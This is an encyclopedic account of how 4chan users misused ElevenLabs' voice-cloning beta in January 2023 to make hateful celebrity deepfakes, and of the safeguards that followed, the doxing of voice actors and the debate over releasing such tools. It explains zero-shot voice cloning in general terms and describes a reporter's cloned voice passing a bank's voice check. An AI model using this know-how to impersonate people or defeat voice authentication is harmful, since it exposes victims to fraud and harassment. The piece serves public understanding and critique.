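# The misuse of ElevenLabs' voice-cloning beta on 4chan, January 2023

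## The January 2023 beta and the celebrity clips

On 23 January 2023 ElevenLabs, a London startup, opened a beta (a public test version) of its voice-cloning software, which could imitate a person's voice from a short recording. By the following weekend users of 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for offensive humour, were posting audio deepfakes, synthetic clips in which real people seem to say things they never said. In these clips the actor Emma Watson, the podcaster Joe Rogan, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and others seemed to say hateful things. On Monday 30 January the company acknowledged that people were misusing its software.

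### The company and its launch

Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google machine learning engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the data-analysis firm Palantir, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Their long-term aim was to build software that could dub a video into another language while the speaker still sounded like the same person, which requires copying the speaker's voice. In its launch release, ElevenLabs (2023) announced the beta and $2 million in pre-seed funding, in a round led by the Czech venture capital firm Credo Ventures. The dubbing tool was to follow later that year.

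The beta offered text-to-speech, which reads typed text aloud in a synthetic voice, in English and Polish. It also offered voice cloning in a part of the site called VoiceLab, where the company planned to add a tool for designing entirely new voices in February. Earlier in January, the company's developers had described the business on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, as a subscription with a fixed monthly quota of characters to voice. A launch-day interview with Staniszewski, *Synthetic Speech Startup ElevenLabs Raises $2M for AI Voices With Context-Relevant Emotion* (2023), reported about 500 users and about 5,000 more people on a waiting list. Staniszewski said almost all of the users were content creators: YouTubers, newsletter writers, independent authors and news agencies.

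In the launch release, Staniszewski spoke of giving a voice to authors and developers "who couldn't afford one". A partner at Credo said in it that the synthetic voices were already indistinguishable from real ones and had "massively lowered the barriers" to making such audio. The version now on the company's site contains nothing about misuse or the consent of the person whose voice a user copies.

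The founders had thought about both misuse and safeguards. The ethics section of ElevenLabs' *Voice Conversion*, an undated company post that seems to be from 2022, describes a 2020 fraud in which scammers used an audio deepfake of a chief executive to authorise a $35 million bank transfer. It also names disinformation and defamation as dangers, and says developers should introduce safeguards "at the time of development". A second post, ElevenLabs' *This Voice Doesn't Exist*, from the start of January 2023, says the company was working on a watermark, an inaudible signal placed in generated audio so that software can later recognise it. Both posts say the company only partners with clients who accept its terms, which forbid malicious use. That assurance may mean something when a company chooses its clients individually, but it means much less when strangers can sign themselves up on a website.

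### How a few seconds of speech become a voice

Older cloning systems generally needed a lot of clean speech from the target, and an engineer then had to retrain, or fine-tune, a model on it. ElevenLabs advertised cloning without this retraining. It did not publish its design and disclosed almost no technical details except that its models use speaker embeddings. ElevenLabs described these as "a vector representation of a speaker's voice", which is a list of numbers that encodes what makes the voice recognisable.

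Microsoft published a fuller public account of a method of this kind the same month. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) describes VALL-E, a system that can imitate a speaker absent from its training data using three seconds of audio. ElevenLabs' software may well work differently, but VALL-E shows how a voice can be cloned without retraining the model.

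The first step turns sound into codes that a language model can process. An existing audio compressor, EnCodec, cuts the recording into 75 slices per second and describes each slice with eight codes, each drawn from a table of 1,024 entries. Ten seconds of speech become a grid of 750 rows and 8 columns. The first column holds the coarse properties of the sound, including much of the speaker's identity, and the later columns add finer acoustic detail.

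The model then learns to predict such grids. Call the grid for the new speech C, the sequence of speech sounds in the text x, and the codes of the sample recording P. Training adjusts the model to maximize p(C | x, P), the probability it assigns to the correct codes given the text and the sample. Microsoft's researchers trained the model on 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings from about 7,000 speakers. For the part of the model that predicts the first column, any opening stretch of a recording serves as the sample for what comes after it, so the researchers did not have to mark one out. Since the same person usually goes on talking, the model learns to continue in the same voice.

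Cloning relies on that tendency. The user supplies a short recording, its transcript and the new text, and the model continues the recording as if it were the start of a longer utterance. It generates the first column of codes one slice at a time, a second model fills in the other seven columns, and EnCodec's decoder converts the finished grid back into sound. A new voice takes seconds to set up because the sample is an input, like a paragraph pasted into a chatbot, and neither model changes.

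The experiments support this. Wang and colleagues used speaker-recognition software to score the similarity of two voices from -1 to 1. When they withheld the sample from the first model, the score fell from 0.585 to 0.236. Human listeners, rating similarity from 1 to 5, gave the clones an average of 4.38 and genuine recordings of the same people 4.5, although the test used only six listeners and covered 40 speakers. The system also reproduced the emotion in a sample and the echo of the room. But it sometimes dropped or repeated words, and it did worse on a second set of speakers with more varied accents.

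The length of the sample also matters. In its launch release, ElevenLabs claimed good results from samples "as short as 5 seconds", but it asked on its website for a clean recording of over a minute. Staniszewski said in the launch-day interview that a few seconds were enough, "though ideally a full minute". VALL-E's similarity score also rose with longer samples, from 0.382 with three seconds to 0.484 with ten on the more varied set of speakers. For a celebrity, the difference between five seconds and a minute hardly matters, since anyone can find hours of clear speech by Emma Watson or Joe Rogan online.

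Microsoft, by contrast, did not release VALL-E to the public. The VALL-E paper ends with a warning that people could use the system to fool voice identification or impersonate a specific speaker. The Times' *Emma Watson reads Mein Kampf on 4Chan in deepfake audio trick* (2023) attributed the decision to those ethical concerns. AI Business' *Microsoft's VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* was more tentative about the motive and noted that Microsoft had not released the code either. Clark (2024) reported in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft also withheld the successor, VALL-E 2, when it described the system in mid-2024.

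### Who could use it

Practically anyone could use ElevenLabs' version. Free sites such as 15.ai, Uberduck and FakeYou already let hobbyists generate speech in the voices of cartoon and video-game characters, but users mostly had to choose from voices that other people had built. VoiceLab cloned a voice from whatever recording the user supplied. Signing up was quick and free, and users could stay anonymous. The company raised the idea of asking for payment details or an identity document only after the misuse began.

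It is unclear when the beta opened to everyone. On 23 January, thousands of people were still on the waiting list, and the developers had told Hacker News only that they planned to let everyone in by the end of the month, although Gizmodo (2023) described that day's release as an open beta. General access "seems to have opened up" over the weekend of 28 and 29 January, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). If so, the abuse began within a day or two of full public access, rather than most of a week later, as is usually reported.

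### The weekend of 28–30 January

No report ties a particular clip to Saturday 28 January, but Sunday is much better documented. *AI Joe Biden Voice Clips*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, describes a thread that an anonymous user started that Sunday on /pol/, 4chan's politics board. The user linked to ElevenLabs' tool, shared several clips and encouraged others to make their own. Three similar threads followed that day, and they produced clips in President Joe Biden's voice, some silly and others antisemitic or transphobic. People were also using the tool for milder material. Know Your Meme's *ElevenLabs AI* records a YouTube video from the same day in which Obi-Wan Kenobi, the *Star Wars* character, recites a well-known internet joke text.

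Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice's technology site Motherboard, broke the story on Monday. He had found a clip of a voice like Emma Watson's reading from *Mein Kampf*, and one of a voice very close to Ben Shapiro's making racist remarks about the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In another clip, a speaker says "trans rights are human rights" while being strangled. In a fourth, the voice of Rick Sanchez, from the animated series *Rick and Morty*, says he is going to beat his wife to death. That clip targeted Justin Roiland, the actor who voiced Rick, who was then facing domestic violence charges. Roiland had pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors dropped the charges that March.

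Also on Monday, ElevenLabs posted a thread on Twitter that began "Crazy weekend" and conceded "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases".

AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) also listed stars of the Harry Potter films and the directors Quentin Tarantino and George Lucas among the targets. The Times mentioned a racist clip in the voice of the broadcaster David Attenborough, and sexist and transphobic ones in the voices of Biden and the late actor Alec Guinness. Gizmodo judged that a layperson might not be able to tell a fake Rogan clip from his actual podcast, though longer recordings sounded more noticeably robotic.

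Such lists can give a lopsided picture because reporters picked out the worst clips. The Verge found a wide range on the board, from memes and erotic fiction to virulent hate speech. Video game characters, anime characters and YouTubers were especially popular subjects, partly because clean samples of their voices are easy to find. Nobody seems to have counted how many clips were hateful and how many were just jokes. ElevenLabs said in its thread that people were "overwhelmingly" putting the technology to positive use, but it gave no figures.

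The Verge also tested the tool. Its reporters cloned voices in seconds and used them to generate threats of violence and racist and transphobic remarks. They used a clone of Biden's voice to make one clip in which the president announces an invasion of Russia and another in which he says that "pizzagate", a false conspiracy theory about a child-abuse ring run by senior Democrats, is real. This test is the best evidence of what the beta permitted, because it showed that a user could clone a sitting president's voice without his consent and make it declare war.

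The clips spread beyond 4chan. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) described social media users sharing a fake Hillary Clinton reading the same transphobic text as one of the Biden clips, and a fake Bill Gates claiming that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS. According to Know Your Meme, one Biden clip posted on Twitter on 6 February received more than 66,000 likes in two days. At the end of 2025, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, traced the origins of Hitler deepfakes then circulating on TikTok to this beta.

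### Did ElevenLabs' tool make the clips?

Most later retellings assume that the clips were made with ElevenLabs' beta, but the first report was less certain. In it, Cox wrote that 4chan members "appear to have used" the product, based on one post that contained both a broad collection of the clips and a link to the beta. The link suggests a connection, but as Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* (2023) noted, it doesn't establish that every clip in the collection came from the same place. Harrison Dupré went further in *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*, writing that no user had said outright that they were using ElevenLabs' technology.

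That last statement is hard to reconcile with what others saw on the board. Harrison Dupré was working from Cox's article. AFP reported that many posts mentioned ElevenLabs by name, others linked to the tool, and some users claimed the company had banned them. The Verge saw posts with instructions for using it. Know Your Meme documents a thread that opened with a link to the tool and clips that, according to the entry, the poster had made with it. Anonymous claims of being banned are poor evidence alone, but together with the links, the instructions and the timing, they make a strong case that ElevenLabs' software produced a large share of what appeared that weekend.

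The evidence linking any single clip to ElevenLabs is weaker. A YouTuber had posted a fake Biden voice in March 2020, made with older, publicly described speech models, so a convincing Biden clip is little evidence of which tool made it. ElevenLabs confirmed that people had misused its cloning, but it named no clips, did not mention 4chan, and did not answer Cox's request for comment. The company said it could trace any generated audio back to the user who made it, but no published evidence of that kind connects the Watson recording, the most famous of the clips, to an ElevenLabs account. *Celebrities' Deepfake Voices Abused with Malicious Intent*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, still marks the company's role as "alleged".

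## ElevenLabs' safeguards and how each was meant to work

On Monday 30 January, in the Twitter thread that began "Crazy weekend", ElevenLabs (2023) asked users for advice on how to stop the misuse. It said it could already trace any generated audio to the user who made it, and it suggested three further safeguards. It could ask for more information before allowing voice cloning, such as payment details "or even full ID verification". It could require users to show that they had the rights to a voice by recording a text the company chose. Or it could drop VoiceLab and check every cloning request by hand.

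The proposed checks on payment details and identity documents would help establish who the user is. A prompted recording would test whether the user is the person in the sample, or at least has that person's cooperation, which is the relevant test for a case like the Emma Watson clip. Manual approval could do both, depending on what the staff asked for.

ElevenLabs decided within about a day to restrict voice cloning. When The Verge first published its report, anyone could still use the software for free, with no limits on what they made the voices say. On Tuesday 31 January, ElevenLabs announced in a second thread that only paying users would have access to VoiceLab. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities* gives the fullest account of the other measures. Free accounts kept text-to-speech, but only with pre-made voices. ElevenLabs said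 it was banning accounts that made harmful content, and it promised refunds to affected accounts. It is unclear who was due a refund, since the people losing access to cloning were on free accounts. The company also planned to release a tool the following week that would let anyone check whether a clip came from its software.

ElevenLabs almost immediately adopted the mildest of Monday's proposals, which was to require payment details. That summer it introduced a prompted recording, but only for a slower and more elaborate kind of cloning. It kept VoiceLab open and did not check every request by hand. It also does not seem to have required identity documents, since its later statement *An update on our preparation for elections* mentions only contact and payment information.

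### Payment details

ElevenLabs justified the paywall by saying, "Almost all of the malicious content was generated by free, anonymous accounts" (Mollman, 2023, *Scammers are using voice-cloning A.I. tools to sound like victims' relatives*). The company said this made more identity verification necessary.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Cloning had been free, so most accounts were presumably free and anonymous, including those of legitimate users. If 95% of all users had free accounts, those accounts would produce about 95% of the malicious clips even if paying made no difference to behaviour. To show that anonymity encouraged the abuse, ElevenLabs would have had to compare the percentage of malicious clips that came from free accounts with the percentage of all users who had free accounts, and it published neither.

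Requiring payment details could still plausibly deter some misuse, because someone who wants to make one offensive clip for a laugh may not bother if they have to enter a card number. ElevenLabs conceded, in a passage quoted by TweakTown, that payment details "won't always prevent abuse", but said they make users less anonymous and "force them to think twice before sharing improper content".

The price was a small obstacle. When Mollman wrote in early March 2023, the cheapest way to clone a voice with ElevenLabs was a $5 monthly subscription. New customers may have paid less. In a 2023 podcast episode, AARP's *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams*, the computer security professor Jonathan Anderson described cloning the host's voice, with permission, from about three minutes of recordings. The service he used cost $5 a month, with 80% off the first month, and let him keep up to ten cloned voices. Anderson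 didn't name the service. Its monthly price matches ElevenLabs', but other companies may have charged the same. ElevenLabs' 2026 price list, *Flexible pricing for your needs*, offers cloning from $6 a month, with the first month for $1.

The service in the podcast also asked users to tick a box promising not to use the cloned voice for fraud, which takes a second whether or not the user is honest. Such a promise is a form of self-attestation, in which the company relies on users' own statements about what they are doing or what rights they have.

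A payment identifies the subscriber, or at least the cardholder, but not the person whose voice is in the uploaded recording. A subscriber in February could still upload a sample of Emma Watson's voice, as a free user could in January. None of the measures in the second thread involved checking the sample before cloning it or the text before reading it aloud. ElevenLabs began blocking particular voices only later.

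Staniszewski said in Vice's February article *Video Game Voice Actors Doxed and Harassed in Targeted AI Voice Attack* that the new safeguards were "already rapidly reducing instances of misuse". He gave no figures, and misuse would likely have fallen somewhat anyway as the novelty wore off on 4chan.

### Tracing and banning accounts

ElevenLabs said it had "always" been able to trace a clip to a specific user. If so, it could already do this during the weekend of the celebrity clips, but that didn't stop the people who made them, who may not have known about it.

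The company did not publish how tracing worked. Its software ran on its own servers, so it could presumably log each request and search the logs when someone reported a clip. In February it told a voice actor whom harassers had targeted with synthetic audio that it could "track every request". According to Vice, the company acknowledged that its system had produced one clip in the campaign, which used the voice of a video-game character, and said it had the IP address of the person responsible. It denied that its system had made the clips that read out the actors' home addresses.

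An IP address identifies an internet connection, and linking it to a name usually takes the internet provider's help and often a court order. Tracing links a clip to an account, but before 31 January the details the account's owner supplied could be nearly useless. The payment rule could help most here, because a card payment gives investigators a much better lead. Staniszewski said the company would help the authorities identify users who had broken the law.

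Tracing starts only after someone notices a clip, and by then "The damage is done", as the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid put it in Fortune. The records are also private. ElevenLabs told Gizmodo, for *Voice Actors Say AI Is Being Used to Fuel a Nightmarish Harassment*, that "all but one" of the clips people had flagged came from other platforms. That may well be true, but the company was investigating its own involvement, and outsiders could not check its answer.

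Bans depend on the same records and on someone finding the offending clip. The Verge's summary of the policy referred to accounts that people had reported. A ban closes one account, but it doesn't remove a recording that the user has already downloaded and posted elsewhere, or keep the same person from signing up again. When accounts were free and anonymous, a ban was hardly a punishment. The paywall at least made each new account cost money and gave the company payment details to compare with those of banned users.

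Banning users also requires deciding which uses deserve a ban. By June 2023 ElevenLabs had a "Voice Cloning Guide" on its website. According to VentureBeat's summary, the guide prohibited cloning for fraud, discrimination, hate speech or online abuse, and ElevenLabs could suspend accounts and report illegal activity to the authorities. The guide allowed "caricature, parody and satire", along with artistic and political speech that contributes to public debate.

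Under such rules, a clip's purpose matters as well as the speaker's consent. A clip of a fake Joe Biden reciting something silly would probably be acceptable, but one of him giving a transphobic speech would not. Many of the clips 4chan users made that weekend fell somewhere in between, and an obvious joke on a message board can look like news once someone reposts it without the context. An automatic check on the uploaded voice could not settle such cases, so the company had to leave many of them for people to judge afterwards.

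### Checking that the speaker agrees

In its Monday thread, ElevenLabs described the prompted recording as a way of "verifying copyright to the voice". The wording is loose, because copyright protects a recording, not the sound of a voice. The method can test whether the speaker consents. The company shows the user a text they could not have known in advance, the user records it, and software compares the recording with the sample to be cloned. Someone who has only found an interview online will not have a recording of the speaker reading that text.

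In early 2023 Staniszewski told TechTarget's *ElevenLabs and the risks of voice-generating AI* that people could tamper with such spoken checks, and that verifying voices might become harder over time. He hoped the field would settle on a better approach. In the meantime, he said, the company required written permission from the voice's owner for "professional" cloning, which it then offered to business clients. Written permission, like a ticked box, relies on what the customer provides, but a business that signs a contract under its own name has more to lose by lying.

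The company adopted the spoken check anyway when it opened Professional Voice Cloning to the public that summer. ElevenLabs' *Create a Perfect Digital Copy of Your Voice* describes the procedure. The user uploads at least 30 minutes of speech, ideally three hours, and then has ten seconds to read aloud a short text shown on the site. Software compares the voice in this recording with the one in the uploaded files. If they match, the company trains a dedicated model on the files. After five failed attempts, the user has to contact the help centre, where staff verify the voice manually, which was the closest ElevenLabs came in 2023 to its idea of approving requests by hand.

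A match shows that a person with the right voice took part, but not what they agreed to. An actor might read the prompt expecting the clone to narrate one audiobook, and the check cannot prevent other uses. Unless staff make an exception, the check also blocks clones of people who cannot read a prompt, such as the late Alec Guinness, whose voice was among those cloned on 4chan.

Still, a check of this kind would probably have stopped most of the January clips, because few 4chan users could have persuaded Emma Watson or Joe Rogan to read them a sentence. But ElevenLabs described it as a safeguard for Professional Voice Cloning, which it contrasted with its Instant cloning feature. Instant cloning needed only a short sample, so it was the closest successor to what people had used in January. Professional clones were impractical for anyone who wanted to post a joke the same evening, because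 they required far more audio, a more expensive subscription and a wait while the company trained the models in batches, which it promised to run at least once a month.

Starting with professional clones made some sense. The company called them "virtually indistinguishable from the original", so a patient fraudster could do more damage with one. Reading a prompt also adds little work for a customer who has already recorded an hour of speech, but it would make a tool that clones a voice in seconds much less appealing. However, the easiest way to clone a celebrity's voice still required only a $5 subscription and a user's promise.

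Manual approval of voice-cloning requests became less practical as ElevenLabs grew. On 20 June, ElevenLabs (2023) reported over a million registered users, who had generated more than ten years' worth of audio. If one in ten had asked to clone one voice, staff would have had more than 100,000 requests to review.

### The AI Speech Classifier

The public detection tool that ElevenLabs had promised for early February, the AI Speech Classifier, came out on 20 June, more than four months late. The company announced it in the same release as a $19 million funding round and called it the "first of its kind" in generative audio. The company's launch post also presents the tool as new, so there seems to have been no earlier public version.

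The tool lets anyone upload a clip and see whether it contains audio from ElevenLabs. It looks for what ElevenLabs called "certain detectable characteristics" that the company's models leave in their output. The watermark that ElevenLabs had said in January it was working on would instead be a signal added on purpose. Fletcher announced the start of watermarking in 2026 in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*.

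ElevenLabs said the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified audio. Accuracy fell to "over 90%" if someone had added reverb (an echo effect) or passed the clip through a codec (software that compresses audio for storage or streaming). It fell further with more processing, and the company warned that mixing in other audio tracks would also affect the result. The lower figures probably apply to a clip that has gone viral, because social media sites routinely compress uploads and people add music or video.

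The classifier recognised only ElevenLabs' own audio. The company acknowledged that "a plethora of AI content" from other commercial and open-source models remained undetected, so a negative result couldn't show that a recording was genuine. When the classifier did flag a clip, only the company could look up which user was responsible. Techzine's *ElevenLabs takes small step toward combating audio deep fakes* pointed out that the tool did nothing to stop anyone from making a deceptive clip.

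Even a positive result needs care. An accuracy of 99% can hide two kinds of error: missing a clip that ElevenLabs' software made, and flagging one that it didn't make. The company did not give separate rates for these at launch, so assume that the tool is right 99% of the time in both cases. Now suppose that a moderator checks 1,000 clips, of which 10 come from ElevenLabs:

- Of the 10 ElevenLabs clips, the tool flags 99%, or about 10.
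- Of the 990 other clips, it wrongly flags 1%, which is also about 10.

The moderator gets about 20 positive results, half of them false. If the tool were 90% accurate on both ElevenLabs clips and other clips, it would flag 9 ElevenLabs clips and 99 others, and only one positive in twelve would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how many of the clips come from ElevenLabs. If 500 of the 1,000 did, the 99% accurate tool would flag 495 of them and 5 of the others, so 99% of the clips it flagged would be from ElevenLabs. The classifier was therefore much better suited to a reporter checking one suspicious clip from a thread full of ElevenLabs links than to a platform scanning everything its users post.

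Later documentation reports the two kinds of error separately. ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier* gives 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified files, meaning that 99% of the clips flagged in the test were from ElevenLabs and that the tool missed one in five ElevenLabs clips. Precision depends on the mix of clips in the test, which the documentation does not give. If the company tested equal numbers of ElevenLabs and other clips, these figures imply that the tool wrongly flags about 0.8% of the others. In the moderator's original pile, it would then flag 8 of the 10 ElevenLabs clips and about 8 of the other 990, so half the positives would again be false. If ElevenLabs clips made up less than half of the test, the false-positive rate would be lower.

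## Voice actors and the first debate over safeguards

### The doxing campaign

In February 2023, within two weeks of the 4chan clips, harassers used synthetic voices to target much less famous people. Anonymous Twitter accounts posted clips in which video-game voice actors seemed to read out their own home addresses, mixed with racist and homophobic slurs. This was a form of doxing, which means publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment. The AI Incident Database's *AI Generated Voices Used to Dox Voice Actors* dates the incident to 10 February.

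Four of the victims spoke to Vice, which withheld some surnames at their request. In one clip, the speaker introduces herself as an actor called Abbey, gives her address, and then endorses racist killing and the sexual abuse of children. Abbey Veffer, who has worked on *Genshin Impact* and *The Elder Scrolls Online*, later described the attack under her full name. According to *Keep Your Paws Off My Voice* (Shrivastava, 2023), the harasser used her address as the username of a Twitter account, pinned the recording there, and sent her a copy.

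In *AI can clone our human voices*, Veffer told Reynolds that the likeness was "pretty close" to an untrained ear. She worried that her boss would hear it and that she would lose her job, though she later could not identify any harm to her career. Another victim, Tom Schalk, told Gizmodo that his clip "didn't exactly sound like me". The address was real, so it put the actors at risk whether or not anyone believed the voice.

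The victims thought the harassers had picked them for criticising AI. Zane Schacht told Gizmodo that the attacks came after he and other actors had posted about their dislike of generative AI. Schalk described the clips to Vice as "bait from the get go", meant to provoke actors who had voiced concerns. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has publicly identified the harassers. Many voice actors were complaining about AI that month, so someone choosing actors at random might well have picked several critics.

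Twitter handled the complaints badly. By the time Vice published its report, the site had removed one tweet and suspended one account but left up other tweets that clearly broke its rule against publishing private information. Schalk said Twitter's support system had found the post and the account "perfectly fine". Shrivastava reported that Twitter suspended the account and took down the video three days after Veffer complained, but that her address stayed on the site for three months. Reynolds reported that Twitter took three months to remove the tweet itself.

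### The dispute over the tool

In some of the tweets, the harassers said they had made the audio with ElevenLabs. Their accounts had also retweeted a video with a synthetic voice in the style of Agent 47, the assassin in the *Hitman* games. ElevenLabs told the victims that someone had made the Agent 47 audio with its software, but it denied that the software had produced the clips containing the addresses. In a message to Veffer, it blamed "an organized smear campaign", which it believed was a response to its new safeguards.

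This theory has some merit. Harassers have no obvious reason to name their software supplier unless they want to embarrass it. ElevenLabs' new paywall and bans had probably made it some enemies on 4chan, and the harassers could have used a rival site such as Uberduck. But the harassers had shared a clip that the company admitted was its own, so they may have had access to the tool. Schalk also thought the clips were a smear campaign, but against actors who worried about AI. Both theories could be right, since the harassers could have wanted to annoy the actors and the company at once.

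Later coverage disagreed on whether ElevenLabs' software was used to read out the addresses. Kotaku's *Your Favorite Voice Actors Call Out AI Sites Copying Voices Without Consent* said the Agent 47 voice read them, which would mean the software was used for the doxing. Vice had reported that the Agent 47 voice was in a different video. Vice later corrected a follow-up article to say that the same attackers had used ElevenLabs' technology, but not to read out the addresses. The body of that article attributes the claim about the addresses only to ElevenLabs, and a retweet doesn't prove that the same attackers used its technology. The AI Incident Database still lists the company's involvement as alleged.

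ElevenLabs told Vice that "almost all" of the clips it had investigated came from other platforms, and told Gizmodo that "all but one" of the flagged clips did. These statements could both be true if the Agent 47 clip was the only exception. But the company didn't report how many clips people had flagged, so one exception could be a large or small share of them. The statements are also hard to apply to the celebrity clips from January. On 31 January the company had blamed free, anonymous accounts for almost all the malicious content, which it could hardly have known about content made with other companies' systems.

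Outsiders had no good way to check any of this. A sound file doesn't show which program made it. A reporter could imitate a suspicious clip with ElevenLabs' software and compare the two by ear, but if another tool produced a similar result, the test would not identify the source. A proper check required either the company's private records or its public classifier, which did not come out until June. A negative result from the classifier would still not have cleared the company. An independent auditor with access to the records might have settled the matter in February.

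The one clip that ElevenLabs acknowledged was an early test of its promise of accountability. The company said it had the IP address of the person who made the Agent 47 audio, but Veffer still didn't know who had posted the clip of her when she spoke to Reynolds months later. The person who made the Agent 47 audio may have had nothing to do with her clip, but the tracing doesn't seem to have helped her.

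### The case for wide access

ElevenLabs wanted to keep its tools widely available and hold misusers to account afterwards. Its best argument, made in its June post about the classifier, was that being an organisation let it "build and enforce safeguards" that open-source models often lack. A company can keep records, ban people and answer a request from the police. If cloning software is going to exist anyway, it may be better for people to use a version with someone in charge. On this view, shutting VoiceLab would have punished the YouTubers and independent authors who used it honestly, while the people Staniszewski called "a vocal minority" moved to software that keeps no records.

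Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made a related argument in TechTarget that companies learn what is wrong with their models by releasing them to the public and "facing the criticisms". The January beta partly supports him, since ElevenLabs introduced its restrictions within days of seeing the abuse. But much of the harm the company learned from fell on the people whose voices 4chan users cloned, and they had not agreed to help test the product.

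A company can also offer wide access and still check for consent first. Shrivastava reported that by October 2023, Resemble AI required a recorded statement of consent in the voice a customer wanted to clone, and Speechify asked the voice's owner to read out a unique text. Resemble's founder, Zohaib Ahmed, said the companies that make the tools should be responsible for preventing misuse. Resemble's customers included Netflix, so the consent check evidently didn't stop it from running a business, although it may have put off casual users.

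Jonathan Anderson, the computer security professor who cloned a podcast host's voice for AARP, doubted that having users tick a box promising not to commit fraud prevented any fraud, but thought it "probably prevents that website from being sued". He didn't name the service he was talking about, though ElevenLabs' instant cloning relied on a similar promise.

### Farid's case against releasing first

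Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought tracing came too late to prevent harm. He told the Associated Press (AP), in a story carried by Fortune, that someone could move the stock market with fake audio of a chief executive saying profits were down. An investigator might find the culprit a week later, but investors would already have sold their shares. The doxing clips are a clearer example, because identifying the person who published an address doesn't make the address private again.

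He also objected to how the industry launched its products, saying its model seemed to be "let's put it on the internet and see what happens next". That is a fair description of the ElevenLabs beta. The founders had written about fraud and defamation before the launch, but they announced the paywall only after the clips had spread.

Tracing may also deter misuse, but it should deter a bored teenager much more than a fraudster with a stolen card.

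Early evidence of how much damage fake audio does was also mixed. The AP described a video in which a synthetic Biden voice gave a transphobic speech over real CNN footage of him announcing a shipment of tanks to Ukraine, with his mouth altered to match. It drew hundreds of thousands of views in a week. Most Twitter users recognised that Biden was unlikely to say such things, though some seemed to believe the video or were unsure. That is mildly reassuring about outrageous clips, but it doesn't show how people would respond to Farid's example of a chief executive announcing poor profits, which is entirely believable.

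In March, Farid told The Washington Post that courts should hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause (*They thought loved ones were calling for help*, 2023). Liability would give a company a financial reason to look for misuse before a launch. The Post noted that courts had little precedent for this, though Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested in February that the legal protections for social networks might not extend to work created by AI.

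The doxing dispute shows how hard such a case could be to win. Veffer would have needed to prove whose software made the clip, and ElevenLabs held the records that might have shown it. Questions from her, Vice or Gizmodo could not compel the company to produce those records, but in a lawsuit she could at least have asked a court to order it to.

### Free tools and the bank test

Hafiz Malik, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan who works on multimedia forensics, was more fatalistic. "The monster is already on the loose," he told the AP. He asked how to put the genie back in the bottle and answered, "We can't do it." In a few minutes, the AP had used a free online model to make samples that sounded like the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence. If anyone could do that, people could get around ElevenLabs' $5 subscription by using another tool.

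Anderson was inclined to agree. When the podcast's host asked whether the public should demand more of these companies, Anderson said he wanted to say yes but doubted it would make a difference in the long run.

Malik and Anderson may well be right in the long run, but the tools do not seem to have been interchangeable in early 2023. The AP did not report how convincing listeners found its two samples, and a reporter's experiment later that month suggests that quality varied a lot.

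In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, Joseph Cox, who had first reported on the 4chan clips, described testing several voice generators on his own voice. Most struggled with his British accent, but ElevenLabs' handled it well. After several failures, his ElevenLabs clone passed the voice check that Lloyds Bank used for telephone customers, and he could hear his balances and recent transactions. If only one or two products were good enough to do this, restricting them could have prevented some harm until free products became as good.

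Cox also wrote that he had not paid or given any identification, though his article appeared about three weeks after ElevenLabs announced the paywall. The new rule may not have covered his account yet.

The experiment is weaker evidence about fraud in practice, because Cox used his own voice and his own account. A check for the speaker's consent would rightly have let him through, but might have stopped a thief with recordings of him. Lloyds said it had seen no case of a synthetic voice defrauding its customers, and that voice checks had significantly reduced telephone banking fraud. Even if both statements were true, voice checks could still be a poor choice for the future. The bank's website compared a voice to a fingerprint, but Cox had shown that a computer could reproduce a person's voice saying whatever someone typed.

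### Consent, pay and a right to one's voice

For voice actors, the harassment was part of a larger dispute over who may copy a voice and on what terms. The week before the doxing report, Vice published an article about contracts that let producers synthesise an actor's voice, sometimes without extra pay. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), called such clauses "very prevalent" and said some actors could not get hired without agreeing to them. SungWon Cho, who acts in games and animation, had heard from colleagues that the clauses were becoming more common, though he had not seen this himself.

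Sarah Elmaleh, an actor and director who has worked on *Fortnite*, argued that consent "must be ongoing" and that a signature at the start of a job wasn't enough. An actor in a recording booth can refuse to read a line that feels wrong, but a producer with a clone of the actor's voice can produce the line by typing it. None of the safeguards ElevenLabs was discussing dealt with this problem, because the producer in her example already has permission to use the voice.

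Staniszewski told Vice that actors could license their voices to many projects at once and earn royalties without attending every recording session. He said a few dozen had already asked about it. Fryda Wolff, who has appeared in *Apex Legends*, replied that the company had "no idea how voice actors make their living" and pointed to what streaming had done to musicians' royalties. When Vice asked to meet one of the interested actors, Staniszewski suggested Lance Blair. Blair said he was embracing the technology to hear himself as others hear him and to try different ways of approaching a text. He also shared his colleagues' concerns, and he didn't mention licensing income in his reported comments.

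Still, the licensing idea had more support than Wolff's answer suggests. Friedlander told Reynolds that he had once spent six months recording manuals on repairing diesel engines for trains. He could imagine a company paying him to let a synthetic copy of his voice read the updates. He and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to cloning without informed consent and fair pay, and a well-drafted licence could provide both. But getting those terms takes bargaining power. SAG-AFTRA said that clauses giving away digital copies of a performer were void until the employer had negotiated them with the union, but a NAVA survey found that most voice actors were not union members.

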